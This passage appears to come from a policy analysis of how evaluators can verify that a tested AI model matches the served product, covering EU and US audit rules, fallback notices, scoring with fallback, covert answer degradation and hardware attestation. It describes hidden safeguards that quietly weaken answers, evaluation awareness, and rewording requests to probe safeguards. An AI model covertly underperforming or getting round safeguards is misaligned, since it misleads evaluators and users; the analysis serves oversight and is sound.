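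### Must the audited system be the one the public is served?

A test of dangerous capabilities can use a different version of the model from the released product, and it works better on a version without safeguards. But if the results will support a claim about the product, someone has to establish how the two versions differ and check that the product hasn't changed since the test. Rules that require an audit don't necessarily require these checks.

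Developers of the most capable models can use the EU Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Fortune (2026) reports that developers who follow the Code should give external evaluators free access. As Charnock and colleagues read the Code, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, and evaluators who monitor a model after release should get access to the versions with the fewest safeguards and to those versions' reasoning. Evaluators must also assess how well the safeguards work, including when someone is trying to get around them.

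Together, these provisions suggest testing models both with and without safeguards. That would reveal a restriction if the safeguarded version matched the public product and the evaluator tested the restricted subject. None of the provisions that Charnock and colleagues discuss requires the evaluator to confirm that the two versions match. Monitoring after release is closest in time to the public product, but it focuses on versions that the public doesn't get.

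The Code's requirements for evaluators were also unsettled in the summer. In June, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on how independent and qualified external evaluators should be. The workshop was planned for July, weeks before the Commission's enforcement powers began.

**The Commission's own evaluations.** Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and it can evaluate a model itself. The Act lets it request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". According to Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy organisation that supported the change, a draft of the detailed rules went much further: it listed the model's weights, its hosting infrastructure, inspection of the system's state, and every level of access the provider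 gives its own employees.

The draft comes closest of these rules to covering the served system, because hidden prompts, steering, adapters and routing all operate on the hosting infrastructure, where an inspector with employee-level access could look for them directly. The Future of Life Institute also argues that a precise list would prevent long legal disputes over what the Commission may see. However, the right to inspect would not require the Commission to compare every audited version with the product, and the Commission would have to inspect while a restriction was active to find it.

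Apollo Research says evaluation awareness could undermine the aims of laws including California's SB 53. That law requires large developers to publish a report on a new frontier model, including how far third-party evaluators were involved, but it gives evaluators no right to test the model. The 2025 version of another California bill, SB 813, would let approved private bodies certify developers, who could then use the certificate in their defence if someone sued them over harm. A third bill, AB 1405, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state.

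A mismatch between the version examined and the version released matters more when the examination leads to a certificate. If the certificate helps a developer in court, a plaintiff harmed by the product needs to know that the certifier examined that product or a version with known differences. Enrolment can keep out unqualified or dishonest auditors, but a developer can still give a qualified and honest auditor the wrong version.

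**The White House accord.** On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an agreement on advanced AI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An external auditor could examine how a company decides to restrict its models, which might have revealed the June safeguard before release. But hiring an auditor doesn't by itself give that auditor access to the servers that customers use. Because the accord is voluntary and can't be enforced in court, a company could refuse such access without legal penalty under the accord.

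### Evaluators inside the companies

Earlier in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing third-party evaluators inside AI companies as the first of three steps in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. These pledges don't give outside evaluators a legal right of entry.

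An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company for months, could solve several problems that outside testers can't. They could watch a product change and ask the engineers why a classifier exists, rather than having to infer a restriction from a few hundred of the model's answers.

How much of this happens depends on the terms of access. An evaluator who sees only new models before release is in much the same position as METR or AISI, but stays longer. To expose a hidden restriction, the evaluator would need to see the live product's settings, compare responses to flagged requests with and without the restriction, and be free to publish the result even if the company objects. Otherwise, a confidentiality agreement like METR's could prevent the evaluator from telling the public about a restriction they found.

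Embedded evaluators could also become too close to the company. They would depend on it for access and daily working relationships, and might come to see a disputed safeguard as the company does. Rotating the staff and having an outside organisation pay them would reduce this risk, but would also lose some of the detailed knowledge that makes embedding useful.

### Dependence on the developer

This conflict of interest affects every evaluator that needs a developer's permission. If an evaluator publicly says it suspects a company of weakening its model, the company might not invite it to test the next one. The evaluator can foresee that loss, so it matters even if the company never makes a threat.

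Adan and colleagues studied this kind of dependence in twelve African evaluation projects and three joint tests by government AI safety institutes. They consider an evaluator independent only if it can use its own judgement, run and repeat the tests, and keep testing over time. Teams that designed their own tests but didn't control the infrastructure were never more than partly independent. This follows partly from the definition, since an evaluator that a provider can cut off fails one of the conditions. The study still shows how often a provider can cut off evaluators who choose their own tasks.

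Evaluators can also depend on one another. In a 2025 joint test of AI agents, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, while Singapore and the UK led the testing. Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran the models. An institute that didn't run the models itself would have to rely on its partners' logs to find out whether a safeguard had interfered with its tasks.

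Money is the easiest part of the conflict of interest to address. METR refuses payment for its evaluations. SecureBio accepts funding for some assessments, but never on condition of a particular result, and discloses the arrangement. Tech Policy Press published a proposal for frontier companies to pay into a common fund, so that no evaluator would depend on the company it was testing. The Frontier Model Forum would provide the initial money, so the industry as a whole would still be paying for its own assessment.

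AVERI has a milder version of the same problem, because its donors include employees of leading AI companies. The Decoder reports that its founder, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy at OpenAI, described them as people "who know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. That motive is plausible, since employees who give their own money may disagree with their employer. Disclosing the donations at least lets readers take them into account.

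None of these funding arrangements stops a developer from withdrawing access. Developers may still have reasons to keep critical evaluators. A favourable report is worth more from an organisation that has published unfavourable ones, and dropping a respected evaluator after a bad result would attract attention. These incentives probably give METR and AISI some protection, but they do much less for a small university group, which a developer could refuse without anyone noticing.

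A legal right of access would be stronger protection. The Commission has one under the AI Act, but independent researchers generally don't. Adan and colleagues note that people who probe models risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats, and that other researchers have called for a safe harbour, a promise that companies won't punish good-faith testing. Some tests for covert degradation would especially need that promise, because sending the same sensitive tasks from several accounts can look a lot like an attempt to get around a safeguard.

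## How could developers show which model answered?

Evaluators who use the public interface can set affected answers aside only if the developer marks them. The developer could attach a notice to each answer, hand over a log after the test, or promise never to interfere in secret, but all of these rely on the developer's honesty. Attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement about the software and model it ran, relies less on that honesty but requires the developer to reveal more about how its service works.

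### What Fable 5 users see now

Since the June reversal, Anthropic has marked the requests its safeguards act on, including those about frontier AI development. The form of the notice varies by product.

In the apps, flagged requests to Fable 5 go to an Opus model. The user sees a notice, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. If the user turns off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. This setting suits testers who want only Fable 5's own answers, because nobody can mistake a pause for a weak answer.

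The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a test with a harmless prompt can still trigger a switch, for instance when an agent opens a web page about malware partway through.

Through the API, Fable 5 by default returns a refusal instead of switching models, as Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes. The server reports the request as successful, sets the stop reason to "refusal" and usually gives a category, such as "cyber", "bio" or, for AI development, "frontier_llm". Testing software that checks only for error codes would miss the refusal and could record an empty answer as the model's failure.

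API customers can opt in to fallback and either let Anthropic choose the fallback model or list up to three themselves. If a switch occurs, the response names the model that produced the answer, marks where one model took over from another, and includes every attempt in a usage list, even the one that ended in a refusal.

Evaluators should count switches from the usage list, because not every switch has a marker. After a conversation falls back, Anthropic's servers can send its later turns straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Those turns carry no marker because no model refused them. If a classifier flagged a 100-turn task at turn 10, a tester who counted markers might find one affected turn when the fallback model had answered 91.

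The servers identify a conversation by its opening, so a second run of the same task within the hour might also go straight to the fallback model. Repeated runs would then be less independent than they seem. Evaluators can avoid this by spacing the runs out, or by turning fallback off and retrying refused requests themselves.

Other details can change a score even when the two models stay the same. If a classifier interrupts a streamed answer, the fallback model continues from the partial text. If the answer isn't streamed, the fallback model responds without seeing that text. If the fallback model is overloaded, the tester gets a refusal. Two laboratories could therefore get different results from the same task, so both should publish these details.

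The limits that Anthropic trained into Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 leave no such record. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the limits cover work such as improving language model architectures and optimising kernels, the low-level programs that run on AI chips. Anthropic says the models perform about as well as Opus 5.5 in those areas.

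### OpenAI's notices

OpenAI now asks some users before it changes the model. When a request about cybersecurity or biology needs additional safety checks, OpenAI may offer to retry it with a faster model that may be less capable. Testers who see this offer can decline it, or accept it and record the change.

OpenAI rerouted some GPT-5.3-Codex requests within Codex but planned a different response for the API. A post in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's warning that after suspicious activity it might temporarily revoke access and return the error code "cyber_policy", which an evaluator couldn't mistake for a poor answer.

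OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, which covers newer models, also says that the API and Codex have different safeguards, so evaluators should not combine their results. According to the same document, OpenAI may limit access while it reviews an account's activity, so one suspicious task could interrupt unrelated tasks later in the same test. Evaluators should rerun the interrupted tasks instead of counting them as failures.

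### How to report a score with fallback

When Vals AI tested Fable 5.1 with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks, it published counts of the tasks that used a fallback. Its *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives two scores for several benchmarks, one that includes the fallback answers and one that counts every task with a fallback as a failure. Readers can also use the counts to calculate a score for only the tasks without a fallback.

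| | SRE Bench | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with fallback | 195 of 262 (74.4%) | 23 of 267 (8.6%) |
| Score with fallback answers included | 22.9% | 85.0% |
| Score with those tasks counted as failures | 10.7% | 79.0% |
| Score with those tasks excluded (calculated) | 41.8% | 86.5% |

On SRE Bench, pass rates of 22.9% and 10.7% across 262 tasks equal 60 and 28 passes. Fable 5.1 therefore passed 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone (41.8%) and 32 of the other 195 with help from a fallback model (16.4%).

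The 22.9% figure is the relevant one for customers who leave fallback on, and 10.7% is relevant for those who turn it off. The 41.8% figure applies only to work that doesn't trigger the safeguards. It isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark, because the flagged tasks may have been harder or different in other ways.

None of the three scores shows what the model could do without safeguards. If its results on the 67 unaffected tasks stayed the same, its score would be between 10.7% if it failed every flagged task and 85.1% if it passed them all. A range that wide supports almost no conclusion about the model's ability. The same calculation for Terminal-Bench gives 79.0% to 87.6%, which is narrow enough to be useful. Evaluators can calculate these ranges only because the fallback is visible.

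Excluding tasks is harder when the safeguard acts partway through a run. In *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong*, the biology data company LatchBio found that on some of its benchmarks, most of Fable 5.1's refusals came after the model had begun its analysis. The median such run had produced about 1,900 tokens and executed four commands before it was blocked. Whether a classifier flags a task can then depend on which files the model opens, so one attempt might trigger it and the next might not. If the evaluator drops only the flagged attempts, the remaining ones will over-represent approaches that avoided the classifier.

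To compare models fairly, an evaluator should exclude the same tasks for all of them. Agents' Last Exam did this with the tasks on which Fable 5's safeguards had acted.

An evaluator should publish the share of affected tasks even when a model does well. On 4 September, Vals AI reported that Fable 5.1 had taken first place on its RSI Index, a set of five tasks in autonomous language model research, with 35.03% to Opus 5's 32.10%. Anthropic restricts Fable 5.1 on this kind of research, but the announcement doesn't include the share of tasks that fell back to another model. Because Fable 5.1 beat Opus 5, an Opus model probably didn't do most of the work. Still, readers can't tell whether Fable 5.1 would have led by more without the restriction.

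### The "with fallback" label

In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) labeled its Fable 5 result as having "Opus 4.8 as fallback model" and reported fallback on about 8% of the index's tasks. On GDPval-AA, a test of everyday professional work, it recorded fallback on 2% of tasks.

This was good practice for a public ranking. Readers could see which two models had contributed to the score and roughly how often the weaker one had taken over. But Artificial Analysis gave only the blended score in its announcement, so readers couldn't calculate how Fable 5 had done alone.

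The label became less informative in September. For Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) used Anthropic's "default" fallback, which selects a model according to the category of the flagged request. The announcement names the two possible models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but the model's name on the site's comparison page identifies the fallback only as "Default Fallback". Anthropic can change which model that setting selects, so the same label could later describe a different combination. An evaluator can prevent this by listing the fallback models itself.

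Artificial Analysis also changed the unit it used to report fallback. In June it gave fallback's share of tasks (8%), and in September it gave fallback's share of output tokens (about 4%). The drop doesn't show that safeguards intervened half as often. If fallback answered 8 of 100 tasks with 1,000 tokens each, and the main model used 2,000 tokens on each of the other 92, fallback would account for 8% of tasks but about 4% of tokens.

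Readers also need to know which version of the test was used. Fable 5.1 scored 66 on the Intelligence Index at its release but 53 in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5*, presumably because the site had since revised the index. Someone who compared the two scores without knowing the versions might suspect that Anthropic had weakened the model.

### Do visible notices weaken a safeguard?

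Anthropic was right that people can probe a visible safeguard. Someone who wants forbidden help can keep rewording a request, learning from each notice that a version has failed, until one works. To withstand this, the developer has to flag a wider range of requests, including more harmless ones.

Secrecy does make such probing slower. With a visible notice, an attacker needs only one request to find out whether a wording avoids the safeguard. Without one, the attacker has to grade answers and compare scores. If a model passes 60% of tasks at full strength and 20% when weakened, the earlier formula for comparing two scores gives about 20 tasks to test one wording and another 20 for comparison.

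Anthropic's later system cards support the claim that robust safeguards block more harmless work. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity and accepted that its classifiers would block some harmless requests. It did the same for Opus 5.5 but called the wider margin temporary.

Visible safeguards seem to block fewer legitimate requests as the developer improves its classifiers. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that the company considers the new safeguards equally robust. These are Anthropic's own measurements, and fewer blocks could also mean that users sent fewer risky requests. But the results suggest that a developer can reduce false positives without hiding the safeguard.

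Anthropic also makes probing more expensive without hiding the notice. It charges API customers for some refusals, in categories where it measures few false positives. As of September 2026, these categories included "frontier_llm". If Anthropic's measurements are right, the extra false positives it had warned about in June were no longer a large problem by then.

Secrecy has benefits, but it also creates suspicion among people whose requests the safeguard never touches. Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect 0.03% of requests, or 300 in a million. Suppose half of those 300 answers are poor, and 5% of all other answers are poor for ordinary reasons. The safeguard would then cause 150 poor answers, and ordinary mistakes would cause almost 50,000. For every user who got a poor answer because of the safeguard, more than 300 others would get one for ordinary reasons and have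 no way to rule the safeguard out.

Evaluators have the same problem, and it affects everyone who reads their results. The case for secrecy is strongest just after a release, when the developer has had little time to make its classifiers robust. That is also when evaluators publish the scores that get the most attention. A developer that can't yet make a safeguard visible could delay the release or restrict the subject more broadly for a few weeks. Both options have significant drawbacks, but neither would mislead evaluators.

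### Exemptions and delayed logs

A developer could hide a safeguard from the public and still exempt vetted evaluators from it. Similar access programmes already exist in other fields. Anthropic lets organisations apply for Mythos 5.2 if they work on cybersecurity or biomedical research, and OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes more permissive access for security researchers. Neither company designed these programmes for people who study AI development, so Kapoor's group would have needed a new one.

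An exemption from the safeguard lets an evaluator test the model's dangerous capabilities at full strength. To learn what customers get, the evaluator would also have to run the same tasks through an ordinary account. The difference between the two scores would measure the safeguard's effect.

The developer would still decide who qualifies for an exemption. It would also know which account belongs to the evaluator, so it could give that account better service than others get. An exemption also can't remove limits the developer trained into the weights, like those in Mythos 5.2.

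Alternatively, the developer could leave the safeguard on during the test and give the evaluator a confidential log after the evaluator submits its final scores. The log would record, for each request, whether the safeguard had acted, at which step and by what method. In the earlier example of hidden weakening, the evaluator could use the log to correct the score from 48% to 60%.

Delivering the log only after the test ends would prevent testers from using it to find wordings that avoid the classifier. The evaluator could still publish the share of answers affected and the corrected scores without revealing which wordings triggered the classifier. For testing a public product, this seems better than exempting the evaluator from the safeguard, because the evaluator uses the same system as customers. It is worse for measuring how dangerous the model is, because it shows which tasks the safeguard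 affected but not how the model would otherwise have done on them.

The weakness of this log is that the developer writes it. An evaluator could include some requests that the developer has agreed are restricted and check that the log lists them. This would catch careless logging, but not a developer that removed only the embarrassing entries.

The developer could also publish a hash of each day's log before it sees any scores. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and even a small edit to the file produces a different code. Publishing it early would stop the developer from secretly rewriting the log later, but not from making false entries to begin with. Someone with access to the servers would have to check for those. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei wants the law to require embedded evaluators with employee-like access, who could do this.

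### Pledges, system specs and whistleblowers

Forethought's proposed pledge would rule out "undisclosed, conditionally applied inference-time interventions" that degrade or alter answers. How much this would help evaluators depends on what counts as disclosure. Anthropic had described the June safeguard in its system card, so it could have claimed to meet a loosely worded pledge. To prevent this, Forethought wants companies to announce such measures prominently, not in an obscure part of a model card.

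Even from a prominent announcement, a tester would learn only that the developer may degrade some answers, not which ones. To protect evaluations, the developer would have to pledge to include a notice with each affected answer, or at least to provide a log after the test.

The word "conditionally" also leaves gaps in the pledge. When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning in March, it did so for everyone, regardless of user or subject. The pledge probably wouldn't cover that change, or the limits trained into Fable 5.2. That boundary is defensible because changes that affect everyone also affect evaluators, who can measure them, but it means the pledge doesn't promise customers constant quality.

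The wording is too broad in another respect. Developers may have good reasons to alter some answers, for example by adding an instruction about crisis helplines when a user seems suicidal. A ban on every unannounced change would also prohibit these measures unless the developer lists them somewhere.

Forethought's proposed system spec, which would cover the whole product, could contain that list. Evaluators would need it to state which subjects trigger an intervention, what the intervention does, what the user sees, and when each rule took effect. They could then choose tasks inside and outside the restricted subjects and compare the notices with the rules.

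More simply, a company could declare that its existing model spec or constitution applies equally to every product built on the model. The June safeguard would then have clearly conflicted with the constitution's passage on deceptive sandbagging, even though that passage is addressed to Claude.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company keeps the promises in its pledges and specs, but employees can. Several teams would probably know about a safeguard like the one in June, because people have to train a classifier, choose a way to weaken answers, test the result and install it on the servers. Without a pledge, they might regard the safeguard as an ordinary product decision. A pledge would give them a clear standard for reporting a breach. They would also need protection from dismissal and from lawsuits over confidential information, since the evidence would be largely internal code and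 settings.

Whistleblowing is less likely to expose a very narrow intervention. Once the tools exist, a few people could use them on a single customer or research group, and most of the company might never notice. Forethought also warns that governments could press companies to use such tools for the governments' own purposes, as they have pressed social media companies to hide or promote certain speech. A public pledge would give a company a reason to refuse, but a legal order might override it.

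Forethought itself calls the protection from pledges "rather weak" and expects independent verification to replace it eventually.

### How attestation works

The trusted hardware that Cai and colleagues favour over testing answers is called a trusted execution environment. It is a sealed area of a processor whose contents even the owner of the computer is not supposed to read or change. Nvidia offers the technology in its Hopper and Blackwell chips. A basic version of the check would go as follows:

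1. The developer publishes the software that runs the model, along with a hash of the weights. Anyone can build the software and calculate the hash it should have.
2. When the server starts, the hardware hashes each piece of software before running it. The software then hashes the weights as it loads them.
3. The tester sends a random number. The chip combines it with the hashes and signs the result with a secret key that only the chip holds.
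4. The tester checks the signature with the manufacturer's public certificate and compares the hashes with the published ones. The random number proves that the statement is new and not a copy of an old one.
5. The tester sends the request through an encrypted connection that ends inside the sealed area, so the operator can't read or alter it on the way.

The hardware can combine many measurements into one value by updating it for each component:

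m' = H(m, H(c))

Here c is the next component, H is the hash function, m is the value so far and m' is the new value. Changing, adding or reordering a component changes the final value, so a tester needs to compare only that one short value.

The signature proves what software the chip measured, but it alone can't prove that a particular answer came from that software, because someone could replace the answer on its way to the customer. Wu and colleagues describe later designs that address this problem. In some, the provider signs the response together with details of how it was produced. Others link the attestation to the request and record later changes to the output. A system called AEGIS protects the relay by placing the forwarding software in a sealed environment that the customer checks before sending any readable text.

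These signatures would give an evaluator much better evidence than the model name in an ordinary response, because a relay can change the name but can't forge a valid signature without the key. However, a signature protects only the fields it covers.

### What attestation costs

Cai and colleagues measured the overhead of the sealed environment by running Llama 3 8B, a fairly small open-weight model, on one Nvidia H100 chip with and without it.

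| Measure | Requests at once | With sealed environment | Without | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | 1 | 71 ms | 65 ms | 9% longer |
| Time to first token | 64 | 79 ms | 68 ms | 16% longer |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 99 | 117 | 15% fewer |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 943 | 971 | 3% fewer |

Commercial services handle many requests at once, so the 3% loss of throughput is probably the most relevant figure for a provider's costs. Most users wouldn't notice an extra 11 milliseconds before the first word. However, the experiment used one chip and a small model. Frontier models run across many chips, which would also have to exchange data securely, so the slowdown could be greater.

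Zero-knowledge proofs are an alternative that doesn't rely on special hardware. They let a provider prove mathematically that it performed a calculation correctly without revealing the weights. Cai and colleagues write that the extra computation is still substantial for large language models.

The larger obstacle to attestation is what developers would have to disclose. Cai and colleagues say attestation needs open-source software and a way to distribute or verify model hashes. A company that hosts open-weight models could do this fairly easily. The developer of a closed model could publish the hash without the weights, but outsiders couldn't calculate the hash themselves or know what the hashed file contains.

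Such a hash would still be useful if an evaluator had tested the same file. METR or AISI could record the hash of a pre-release model, and customers could later check that the public service loaded identical weights. This would answer a common doubt about whether the developer changed the model between pre-release testing and launch.

### Why checking the weights is not enough

Checking a hash of the weights would not distinguish Fable 5 from Mythos 5. The two models share weights, but Fable 5's safeguards greatly lower its results on some cybersecurity tests.

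Hidden prompts and steering vectors don't change the weights, so a hash of the weights would not reveal them. The table below shows what a fuller attestation would have to cover.

| Hidden change | Would a hash of the weights reveal it? | What else the attestation must cover |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden prompt | No | The software that assembles the prompt, and the final text it sends to the model |
| Steering vector | No | The software that runs the model, the vector and its strength |
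| Low-rank adapter | No | Every adapter file the server can load |
| Less reasoning or context | No | The settings used for this request |
| Another model for some requests | Only if the statement concerns the model that answered | The router, and a signature on each answer |
| Compression | Only if the server hashes the compressed copy | Any software that converts the weights after loading |

Even a complete list of hashes doesn't show that the software is harmless. If the published program contains a rule to weaken answers about distributed training, the hardware will still correctly attest to it. Somebody has to read the code to understand what the rule does. Developers may be unwilling to publish safeguard code, so an independent auditor could inspect it privately and publish the hash of the version it approved. Customers would then have to trust the auditor's judgement as well as the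 hardware.

Approved hashes would go out of date quickly, because each update to a system prompt or classifier would need a new hash and possibly another review. If the software could read settings that the hashes don't cover from outside the sealed environment, the developer could change a steering vector's strength without changing any hash. The auditor would have to confirm that no such setting could alter an answer.

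Cai and colleagues note that attestation moves trust from the provider to the hardware manufacturer. A developer suspected of degrading its model may also own the building where the chips run, so the hardware has to resist tampering by someone with physical access.

A developer could also limit attestation to the servers that auditors use and weaken answers on the rest. Ordinary customers would therefore need signed statements too, and enough of them would have to check the signatures.
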